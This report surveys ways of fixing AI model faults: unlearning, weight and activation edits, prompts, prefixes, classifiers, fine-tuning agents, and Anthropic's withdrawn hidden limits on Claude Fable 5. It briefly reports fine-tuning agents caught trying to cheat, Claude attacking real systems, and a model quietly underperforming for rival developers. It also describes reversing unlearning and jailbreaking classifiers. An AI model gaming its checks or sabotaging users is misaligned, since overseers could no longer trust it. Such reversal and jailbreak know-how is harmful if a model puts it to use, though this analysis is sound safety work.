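In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before unlearning and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

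The detailed figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in WMDP-cyber. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

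The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some created something like a backdoor, so that cybersecurity text triggers a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. Others, including gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the right answers, let the answer form in the middle layers and then suppressed it near the output. They did this by amplifying neurons that are active on all text, typically to between 3 and 50 times their former strength.

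Small reversals undid much of the effect. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring only a few dozen made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. For two other methods, reversing a single internal shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Changes this easy to reverse can't have deleted much of the knowledge. Restoring neurons to their earlier state requires the original model, whose owner already has the knowledge, so the neuron result is more useful for understanding the edit than for attacking it.

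The other nine models may still store the fact in some form that this test doesn't detect, even if they rank the right answer low.

Factual edits have a similar weakness. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT seem to work by redirecting the model's attention, leaving the original fact in place. Switching off a small part of the edited model recovered more than 80% of the original facts in the set used to choose that part, and 70% in other edits. Wen and Zhang had taken it as a sign that ROME erases old knowledge well when "Microsoft" did not return, but the newer result suggests that the original fact may still have been in the model.

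Removing a fact is hard partly because it isn't stored in one place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the number ranged from 44 to 273. Those neurons also affect other answers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the word "John" to answers about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel.

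### Attempts at permanent removal

One way to suppress knowledge is to clamp, or hold down, features of a sparse autoencoder while the model runs. In *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) clamped features only under certain conditions, which reduced a model's ability to answer harmful questions while preserving its performance on harmless ones. However, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp.

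Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, train the suppression into the weights. They start with two sets of texts, such as abstracts on advanced virology and on general biology. They look for features that are active on many more tokens of the hazardous set, and keep those for which the ratio

ρ = total activation on hazardous texts / total activation on benign texts

is above a threshold. They then train an adapter to minimize

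α·L(unlearn) + β·L(retain) + γ·L(coherence)

where the first term is the activation of the chosen features on hazardous texts, the second is any change in the model's activations on benign texts, and the third is any change on a few harmless sentences close to the hazardous topic. The table compares the result for Llama 3.1 8B with two earlier methods. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text toward a random direction, and ELM trains the model to treat the topic as it would a harmless one.

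| Measure | Original | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology questions | 68.3% | 41.4% | 34.5% | 30.9% |
| Ordinary biology questions | 76.8% | 62.2% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| MMLU | 61.2% | 55.3% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| Fluency on related topics, 0 to 2 | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

CRISP lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to near the level of guessing, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell by under 3 points. But the edited model's text on related topics was clearly less fluent than the original model's. On hazardous cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 29.4%.

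"Persistent" in CRISP's full title means that the change is stored in the weights, so nobody can leave it out by running different software. It doesn't mean that the change would survive an attempt to reverse it. A low multiple-choice score doesn't show that it would, because the Fellows study found such scores misleading. CRISP also trains the model to suppress features when hazardous text appears and to behave normally otherwise, which seems similar to the backdoor type of hiding.

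Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edit the weights directly, without further training. Their method, PISCES, works on the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. It uses a sparse autoencoder to write each one as a sum of feature directions,

v = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

and finds the features that stand for a concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, by checking which words they make more or less likely. In the neurons that express such a feature strongly, PISCES replaces its amount m with a negative number and rebuilds the vector. The neuron then pushes against the concept whenever it fires.

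On Gemma 2 2B, the model edited with PISCES kept 14% of its original accuracy on questions about the erased concept and 84% on similar topics. MEMIT did almost as well on the concept, at 16%, but kept only 38% on similar topics. After retraining, models edited with AlphaEdit, RMU and ELM regained 79% to 85% of their original accuracy on the concept. PISCES was 28% to 38% more robust to retraining than the leading erasure methods, which is an improvement but far from proof that it deletes the knowledge. It may partly suppress the knowledge instead, since it writes an opposing push into the weights.

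Better results require a decision before training. Anthropic has tested a design called GRAM that routes what the model learns about each dual-use subject, such as virology, into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the ability was about as hard to recover afterward. A model trained on filtered data is the right comparison for a claim of removal. GRAM doesn't help with a deployed model that has no such modules.

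### Open weights, hosted models and customers' copies

A weight edit is saved in the model file, so copies of the file include it, but later changes to the model may weaken it. An activation edit keeps its exact effect on the checkpoint it was made for, but only if the serving code applies it. Which of these limitations matters more depends on who controls the model.

The developer of an open-weights model can publish a patched file and ask people to switch, but some will keep the old one. Others will fine-tune the new one and may weaken the patch without noticing, and anyone who wants the fault back can try to undo the patch. So for open models, a weight edit is a reasonable repair for faults that users also want gone, such as repetition loops, but weak protection against misuse.

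*Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering*, a set of notes on RMU, concedes that the method may obscure knowledge more than remove it, but leaves later fine-tuning out of its threat model because a closed provider can always apply unlearning just before serving the model. That reasoning is fair as far as retraining is concerned, since users of a hosted model can't retrain it or switch off a steering vector. But they can still write prompts, and the Microsoft result suggests that prompts can draw out hidden knowledge.

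The defense fails if the provider lets customers fine-tune. An adapter leaves the patched weights unchanged, but its own contribution can cancel the patch, and an adapter trained before the patch may behave differently on the patched base. A steering vector also becomes less exact, because the adapter changes the activations. The provider can reapply the patch after each customer's training or keep the layers around the edit frozen. Either way, and apart from any legal duty to those customers, it has to rerun the tests for the fault on every fine-tuned copy. Testing thousands of copies would be expensive, although a short test could show which ones need further testing.

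Fading can also be useful, because fine-tuning might remove a false fact or a backdoor that someone has planted with an editing method. Cheng and colleagues had this use in mind, but so many edits survived on GPT-J that fine-tuning isn't a reliable way to remove them.

### When a short-lived patch is enough

OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart on average. If nobody changes the weights between updates, a stopgap on a hosted model has to work on only one checkpoint, for about that long. An activation edit suits this well because the developer can build it for the current checkpoint and discard the two together.

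Suppressing a fault without removing it is also good enough when the fault is a bad habit rather than dangerous knowledge. If a patch curbs a model's praise for bad essays ten weeks before a proper fix is ready, users benefit even though the tendency remains in the weights. The same patch on a model that might explain how to make a weapon needs other protection, such as a filter on the answers, because a single successful prompt could do lasting harm. A patch can't really serve as a stopgap for an open-weight release, because the developer can't replace the released copies when the proper fix arrives.

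A temporary patch can easily become permanent. While it is on, complaints stop and the fault disappears from routine tests, so the retraining team may no longer see it. The developer should keep testing the unpatched model too, and set a date on which someone has to remove the patch or justify keeping it.

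## How internal edits compare with other fixes

Developers can often fix a fault, temporarily or permanently, without an internal edit. They can withdraw the update that caused it, change the system prompt, attach a learned prefix, filter inputs and outputs, or fine-tune the model. Whether an edit is acceptable depends partly on how it compares with these alternatives in speed, precision, side effects, durability, reversibility and visibility to users. The comparison can only be rough, because the evidence for each fix comes from a different fault and usually a different model.

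### Withdrawing the update

In April 2025, users had a flattering version of GPT-4o for roughly four days, including about a day for the rollback. OpenAI says the rollback took that long because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

A developer can roll back a model without knowing what caused the fault, and already knows how the old version behaves in real use. But a rollback undoes the whole update. The update was also meant to make better use of users' feedback, their saved memories and more recent data, and the rollback removed those changes too.

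A steering vector against flattery might have kept those improvements, and OpenAI could have switched it on sooner if it had already built and tested one. But the vector would not have removed the cause. OpenAI had added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Editing the finished model doesn't change the rewards, so the next update trained with them could flatter people again. The rollback had the same limitation, so OpenAI also planned changes to its training methods.

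### Changing the system prompt

OpenAI reports that its emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt reduced much of the harm, but it gives no figures. Anthropic measured the effect of a system prompt on Claude Fable 5 in simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged the model's behavior appropriate throughout in 58% of conversations without a system prompt, and in 96% with the prompt used on claude.ai, its chat service. The margins of error are wide (14 and 6 points), but the 38-point difference is much larger.

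The prompt made the model less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which clinicians dispute and which haven't been shown to help. It also made the model less likely to apply diagnostic labels that the user hadn't mentioned. The prompt had less effect on how often the model agreed that self-harm was an effective way of coping, which it sometimes did, and Anthropic is considering a training fix for that.

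The prompt had small side effects. On harmless but sensitive requests in 16 policy areas, Fable 5 refused 0.01% without the prompt and 0.49% with it. But prompts don't always help. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaved appropriately in 92% of long conversations about child safety without a system prompt and in 85% with one.

A prompt also protects only users of the service that includes it. Companies that build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) write their own prompts, and Anthropic can only encourage them to add similar safeguards. For example, in the claude.ai prompt, Anthropic tells the model to recommend a working eating disorder helpline instead of one that has closed, but API customers may still get the old one. Weight editing works best on single facts with one right answer, such as this one, and an edit would reach every customer.

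A developer can apply either a prompt or a steering vector on its own servers within hours, and can remove it to undo the change. A steering vector would reach API customers and might change a habit that persists despite instructions, although Anthropic didn't report testing one on the self-harm replies. A prompt is written in ordinary language, so colleagues can review it, and the public can read it if the developer publishes it.

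Anthropic reports mixed safety results for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt again improved its behavior.

### A learned prefix

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose something between a prompt and an internal edit. Their patch leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a list of 50 vectors in front of the user's text, as if they were 50 extra tokens. Training can set the vectors to any values, so they don't correspond to words. For Llama-2-7B, whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, the patch contains 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

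Training needs a safer model to imitate. In the first stage, the prefix learns to make the faulty model reproduce the safer model's answers. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the faulty model. If p is the faulty model's probability for an answer without the prefix and p₊ its probability with the prefix, training makes

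r = log( p₊(safe) / p(safe) ) − log( p₊(unsafe) / p(unsafe) )

as large as it usefully can, by minimizing −log σ(βr). Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the pairs pull on the prefix. A prefix that doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one has an r of log 4, or about 1.39. The first stage alone hardly reduced toxic language, and the second stage alone made the text much less fluent.

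The main test used prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and the toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity, measured with Llama-2-7B, is higher for less natural text.

| Model | No fix | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Safer model | Perplexity, no fix → prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.67 → 10.85 |
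| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.04 → 14.40 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.09 → 12.55 |

The prefix worked far better than the written instruction, but the instruction was only "Generate safe responses." and at least the two Llama models were not trained as assistants. Anthropic's result suggests that a detailed prompt for a chat model can be much more effective. The size of the prefix's benefit is also uncertain, because in another experiment in the same paper, Llama-2-7B with the toxicity prefix had a toxic rate of 43%, not 12.5%.

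An adapter reduced toxicity by 73%, slightly more than the prefix's 69%. The adapter slowed the model by 24% and the prefix slowed it by only 2.5%, although merging an adapter into the weights normally removes the slowdown. The prefix's main advantage is its small size. It takes up 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for a 7-billion-weight model, so a developer could send it to customers who run their own copies instead of having them download the whole model again. Those customers can detach the prefix as easily as they attach it, so it is a poor defense against anyone who wants the faulty behavior.

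Prefixes interfere with each other, as weight edits do. When Arif and colleagues averaged a prefix against toxicity with one against gender bias, every test prompt produced toxic text again. Training a second prefix to work behind the first gave a toxic rate of 83%. The best result came from training one prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with half of the toxicity examples mixed back in, but the toxic rate still rose from 43% to 58%. These figures are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that prefixes can be combined simply by joining them together.

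### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter checks the conversation with a classifier without changing the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, runs with extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When they detect a risky request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over.

Fable 5 and the unfiltered Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how often the filters raise false alarms. On harmless requests in 16 policy areas, Fable 5 refused 0.01% and Mythos 5 refused 0.03%, so the filters added no measurable refusals. These were test prompts, though, not a sample of live traffic. The test also wouldn't count it as a refusal if a filter passed a request to the weaker Opus 4.8 without good reason. This hurts some users, including people who defend systems, because Fable 5 performs about as well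 as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. One outside testing company also found that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

The filters made a large difference against misuse. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could try for up to 400 turns and start over when blocked. It completed 57% of a set of short cyberattack tasks with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5. In a public contest on a similar system, about 100,000 attempts produced two successful attacks, both on simpler tasks, and no method that worked across all tasks.

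The UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, its testers got answers to single cyberattack questions, and after about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole attack. Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts and plans to update them when someone gets past them. It can do that without changing the model, so a new filter can't damage the model's mathematical ability or tone.

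A filter works well for faults that are rare and easy to recognize, such as instructions for an attack. It works much less well for flattery, because a flattering answer may need to be completely rewritten rather than blocked, and on some topics the filter would trigger constantly.

Filters can also use a model's internals. Anthropic's system includes a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. A probe uses the same kind of information as a steering vector, but its mistakes cause false alarms instead of distorted answers. Like a steering vector, it has to be rebuilt for each model, and in the public contest Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8.

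### Fine-tuning in days

Fine-tuning takes less time than it used to, which weakens the usual objection that it is too slow. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes other models to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports tests of a similar approach on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations.

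For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test questions. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

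closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where 1 is a perfect score. They tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which punishes lopsided fixes. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, the average over several runs was 85%. The fixes also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in most simulated conversations with an adversarial user, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so running five for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, excluding GPUs.

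All the winning methods passed a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. But the check rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. On a 500-question test where the original model scored 60%, a method could lower the score by 8 points and still pass. Anthropic acknowledges that the fixes may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Chen and colleagues also point out that the best scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of about 150 noisy results.

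Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap using just over 2,000 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. However, the early version had many easy faults left to fix because it had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training, while a deployed model has the faults that such training missed.

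The agents also need supervision, because a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic hasn't tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training, so fine-tuning hasn't yet been shown to be more durable than a weight edit, though it seems likely to be.

### What laboratories use internals for

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its goal of fully understanding how models work and now puts more effort into research that should help with safety within about 18 months. Two of its priorities are monitoring models for misaligned thinking they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior.

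Monitoring has become more urgent because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches an answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The work on root causes includes investigations of incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Neither monitoring nor root-cause work changes the model customers are using.

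Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The paper's opening example does involve an edit, in which Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested. The edit was part of the testing, so any side effects could distort the results but couldn't reach customers. Anthropic did similar experiments on Mythos 5.

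The August fine-tuning work also used steering. To reduce sycophancy, nearly all of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents steered the model away from flattery while it wrote those answers, which gave cleaner examples than prompting did. The trained model then ran without steering. By contrast, Anthropic planned to allow steering in a commercial model as part of Fable 5's limits on AI development work, but that plan lasted only days in its original form.

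### Editing, or diagnosing and retraining?

Editing is worth considering because the other fixes have gaps. Some habits are hard to correct with a prompt, rolling back to an older version won't help if that version has the same fault, and a filter can't easily correct tone. An activation edit can be ready within hours and applied for every customer of a hosted model.

Retraining may also fix less than it seems to. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model trained not to flatter people about their essays might still flatter them about their business plans. If a direction represents flattery in general, steering against it could reduce both. The honesty vector that Herbster and colleagues built from workplace mistakes gives this some support, since it also made Llama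 more honest in a deception game.

The other view is that developers should use internals to diagnose a problem and then fix it by training. Training rewards the right behavior, so it can change several mechanisms at once, including ones nobody has identified, whereas an edit acts only on the mechanism an analyst has found. A mistaken diagnosis also does less harm under this approach. An edit along the wrong direction affects every answer, with the losses of ability and weakened refusals described earlier. But if the direction is used only to produce training examples, people can read the examples and throw out the bad ones.

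An edit can also interfere with monitoring. Suppose a developer keeps activations from falling below 2 along an honesty direction, and a probe later in the same layer measures their value along that direction. The probe will never show less than 2, even if the model is dishonest in some other way. Training against a probe's readings carries a similar risk, so it is safer to monitor with some measurements that the fix doesn't use.

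Poor generalization is a problem for both approaches. Steering vectors often work less well outside the examples they came from, and Herbster's result covers one trait. Chen and colleagues found that optimizing for a single benchmark didn't produce a fix that generalized. Their full method used several different benchmarks, which suggests a developer can improve a training fix by widening the set of tests. This result doesn't contradict Lindsey, because the ten failures were narrow and already had good benchmarks, while a newly discovered fault may have none.

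On present evidence, diagnosing a fault and then training the model is the better permanent repair when the fault can be measured well. The case for an edit is stronger in the days or weeks before that repair is ready, but the edit must then work better than a prompt or a rollback, which are easier to understand and have worked in large commercial services. The evidence still lacks a direct test that applies a prompt, a steering vector and fine-tuning to the same fault in the same model, then checks all three on the same variants of the fault and similar harmless inputs.

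The times in the table cover building or switching on each fix. They don't include release tests, which, for the faster fixes, may well take longer than the fix itself.

| Fix | Speed | Precision | Side effects | Durability | How to undo it | Visibility to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing an update | About a day for GPT-4o | Low: undoes the whole update | Loses the update's improvements | Until an update trained the same way | Release the update again | Old behavior returns; OpenAI announced it |
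| System prompt | Hours | Fair, but some habits resist | Slightly more refusals for Fable 5 | While the service includes it | Delete the text | Readable if published |
| Learned prefix | About two hours of training | Aimed at one fault | Less natural text; prefixes interfere | While customers attach it | Detach it | Customers install it but can't read it |
| Filter | Quick to update once built | By subject | Blocks or weakens some legitimate work | Until attackers get around it | Switch it off | Blocks are visible; a change of model may not be |
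| Fine-tuning | Days | Depends on the examples | Possible losses in untested abilities | Stored in the weights; untested after heavy training | Restore the old checkpoint | Only if announced |
| Activation edit | Minutes to hours | One trait, and only on some requests if gated | Can reduce ability and weaken refusals | One checkpoint, while the server applies it | Switch it off | Only if announced |
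| Weight edit | Seconds to hours | Good for single facts, poor for refusal | Can damage ability, and edits add up | Stored in the weights, but fine-tuning can erase it | Subtract the saved change | Only if announced |

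## Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Users can't see an internal edit, so they depend on the developer to tell them about it. This dependence became a public issue in June 2026, when Anthropic announced hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 and withdrew them within two days.

### The release

On June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explained that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics in place of Fable 5. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions, sometimes with harmless requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, quotes the post's list of topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).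 Anthropic promised to tell users every time Opus 4.8 answered instead.

The post left out another limit, described on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic wrote that it would make Fable 5 less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests to build training pipelines or design AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, and the user would see no notice. Anthropic would apply the limit "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

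Prompt modification changes the text the model receives without changing the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually produces an adapter, which a server could attach for only some requests.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The limit could still affect a large share of those organizations' work. If they sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). They are probably heavier users than average, which would lower the figure.

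This restricted how people could use the model rather than fixing a defect in it. Fable 5 was good at this kind of engineering, and Anthropic wanted to give some people less of that ability.

Anthropic limited Fable 5 mainly because the model might speed up other developers, who could build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without matching safeguards. The company admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict people willing to break the terms.

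Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up the company's engineering work but came well short of doubling the pace of progress and wasn't close to replacing senior researchers. These findings weaken the case for rushing out a hidden limit, though a smaller boost to a careless rival could still be a problem. Anthropic could have launched without a limit and added a visible one once it was ready.

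### The protest

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) collected much of it in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called it "appalling" to be underhandedly denied access to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

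Howard's objection applies equally to a limit that users can see, and so does Willison's. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Lambert cared more about the concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use filters that notify the user, even if they were frustrating, and asked why it didn't use one for AI research too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". Because AI research was treated differently, he also suspected that Anthropic was protecting its market position.

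### The reversal

Late on June 10, US time, Anthropic responded to the backlash by announcing that it would make the hidden safeguards visible. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, posted by frb, reproduces the full statement. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could target requests more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for any refusal. The company warned that a visible limit would be easier to work around, so it would have to catch more harmless requests while the classifiers improved.

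On June 11 Anthropic published a revised system card. The table compares the passage on these limits, section 1.5, before and after.

| | June 9 | June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | A less effective answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8 in the apps; a block by default in the API |
| Notice to the user | None | The name of the model that answered, or a reason for the refusal |
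| Method | Prompt modification, steering vectors or fine-tuning, as examples | Classifiers that trigger the fallback |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No figure, but not "the vast majority" of AI development or research |
| Expected side effects | "Minimal behavioral impact" | Not mentioned |
| Main reason | Risk of speeding up other developers | The same |

Anthropic listed the rewrite in a changelog at the front of the card. The changelog also lists two deletions from section 2.4.3.1, which assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers. Anthropic deleted the word "further", which had set these limits apart from Fable 5's other safeguards, and a footnote about the alignment properties of models running with the earlier limits. It removed the footnote as no longer relevant, and the changelog gives the footnote's subject but not its wording.

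The deletion kept the card accurate for the current product, but it also removed information that outsiders had reason to want. A model that quietly underperforms for a rival developer while appearing to help is close to the risk the section assesses. The footnote may have explained how Anthropic distinguished the two, but readers now need a copy of the June 9 card to find out. The list of corrections Anthropic added on June 25 doesn't mention these limits.

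### Distress and reasoning failures

Anthropic kept its account in section 7.6 of how the first version of the limits might have affected the model's welfare, and updated it to clarify that those limits are no longer in use. The section contains the most specific public information about side effects.

Early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, which led to what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The behavior resembled "answer thrashing", in which a model goes back and forth between conflicting answers. Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and internal probes, and found that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than running the model without the limits.

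Anthropic also considered whether the limits went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback to the original version, but still expressed some concerns about the fallback.

Repeated reasoning failures are a loss of quality, whatever one thinks about AI welfare. They show that at least the early prototypes weakened more than Fable 5's advice on training models. The distress measurements can't show whether the launched version was completely free of this fault, because a model could reason worse without showing distress.

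### Which methods ran

The phrase "methods such as" introduces possibilities, so Anthropic said only that it might use steering on a large commercial model. Section 7.6 refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe a steering vector or an adapter attached for certain requests, and perhaps also a changed prompt. Neither the June 10 statement nor the two sections of the card confirm that Anthropic used steering.

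They also don't explain how Anthropic tested the limits for side effects other than distress, or how much worse the affected answers were. Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" but gave no measurements with that claim, and the 0.03% was an estimate rather than a count of the requests affected before the reversal.

Anthropic also did not specify whether a weakened answer would be shallower or wrong. A shallow answer about distributed training wastes some time, but a subtly wrong one could ruin an expensive training run. Anthropic had written that Claude would "still respond helpfully", but the essay on silent safeguards points out that users had no way to check this, so some would suspect sabotage.

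### Secrecy as protection

The case for hiding the limits is that attackers need feedback. The essay describes boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly alters a prompt according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag it. A visible fallback gives attackers that kind of signal after every request, but a slightly worse answer doesn't, because the model might have given the same answer without the limits.

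A rough calculation shows how much this slows an attacker down. Suppose that Fable 5 normally completes some coding task in 80% of attempts, that the hidden limit lowers this to 60%, and that a program can grade the results. To tell the two rates apart with the usual statistical settings, an attacker needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

attempts with each wording. With a visible notice, one attempt per wording is enough. Trying 1,000 wordings would then take about 78,000 attempts instead of 1,000, which is a real obstacle but not an impossible one for a company that trains frontier models. A lone researcher who asks a question once has no chance of noticing. Secrecy therefore works best against the people Anthropic was least worried about.

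If hidden limits are harder to get around, it is also odd that Anthropic didn't use them against cyberattacks, where misuse could do more immediate harm. The essay raises this question but doesn't answer it. Anthropic's apology suggests that it chose secrecy for AI research mainly to save time, since robust visible classifiers for that area weren't ready at launch.

Anthropic's other argument, that a hidden limit can be narrower, deserves more weight. A visible filter has to block a wide range of requests near its target, because attackers can find where the blocking stops. The new version did catch harmless work. One commenter on the essay was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. But that person wrote that the answer was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

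### The cost to users and testers

A user who gets a bad answer from a model with hidden limits can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the developer weakened it. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers and 50% of deliberately limited ones are bad. If the limit affects 0.03% of a user's requests, only about 0.3% of the bad answers come from limited requests. If it affects 30%, about 81% do. Anthropic's estimate would reassure a typical user, but people who train models for a living didn't know which case applied to them.

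That uncertainty affected people Anthropic may never have meant to limit. The essay's author asked friends who work on AI safety, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the limit. Much of that research involves training models or examining their internals, so these friends were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all.

Outside testers have a similar problem. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academics couldn't benchmark the model. A low score might reflect Fable 5's ability or a limit that the test had triggered, and the tester couldn't tell which.

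A visible fallback makes a safeguard's effect on performance much easier to measure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, so the safeguards seem to have lowered the score by about 4 points, though chance may explain part of the difference. Outsiders can't usually run Mythos 5, but they can count how often Fable 5 switches to Opus 4.8 and score those trials separately.

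Visible limits also let users report errors. On June 10, Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" over to Opus 4.8. By the time Understanding AI published its article, the same question got a normal answer. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Complaints may not have been the only cause, and the biology filter was separate from the one for AI research. But users can't report a false positive they can't see, and a hidden limit could expand without anyone outside the company noticing.

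### Concealment or editing?

Anthropic began telling users about the limit and, at the same time, stopped altering how Fable 5 itself answered. The response to the reversal therefore can't show which change mattered more.

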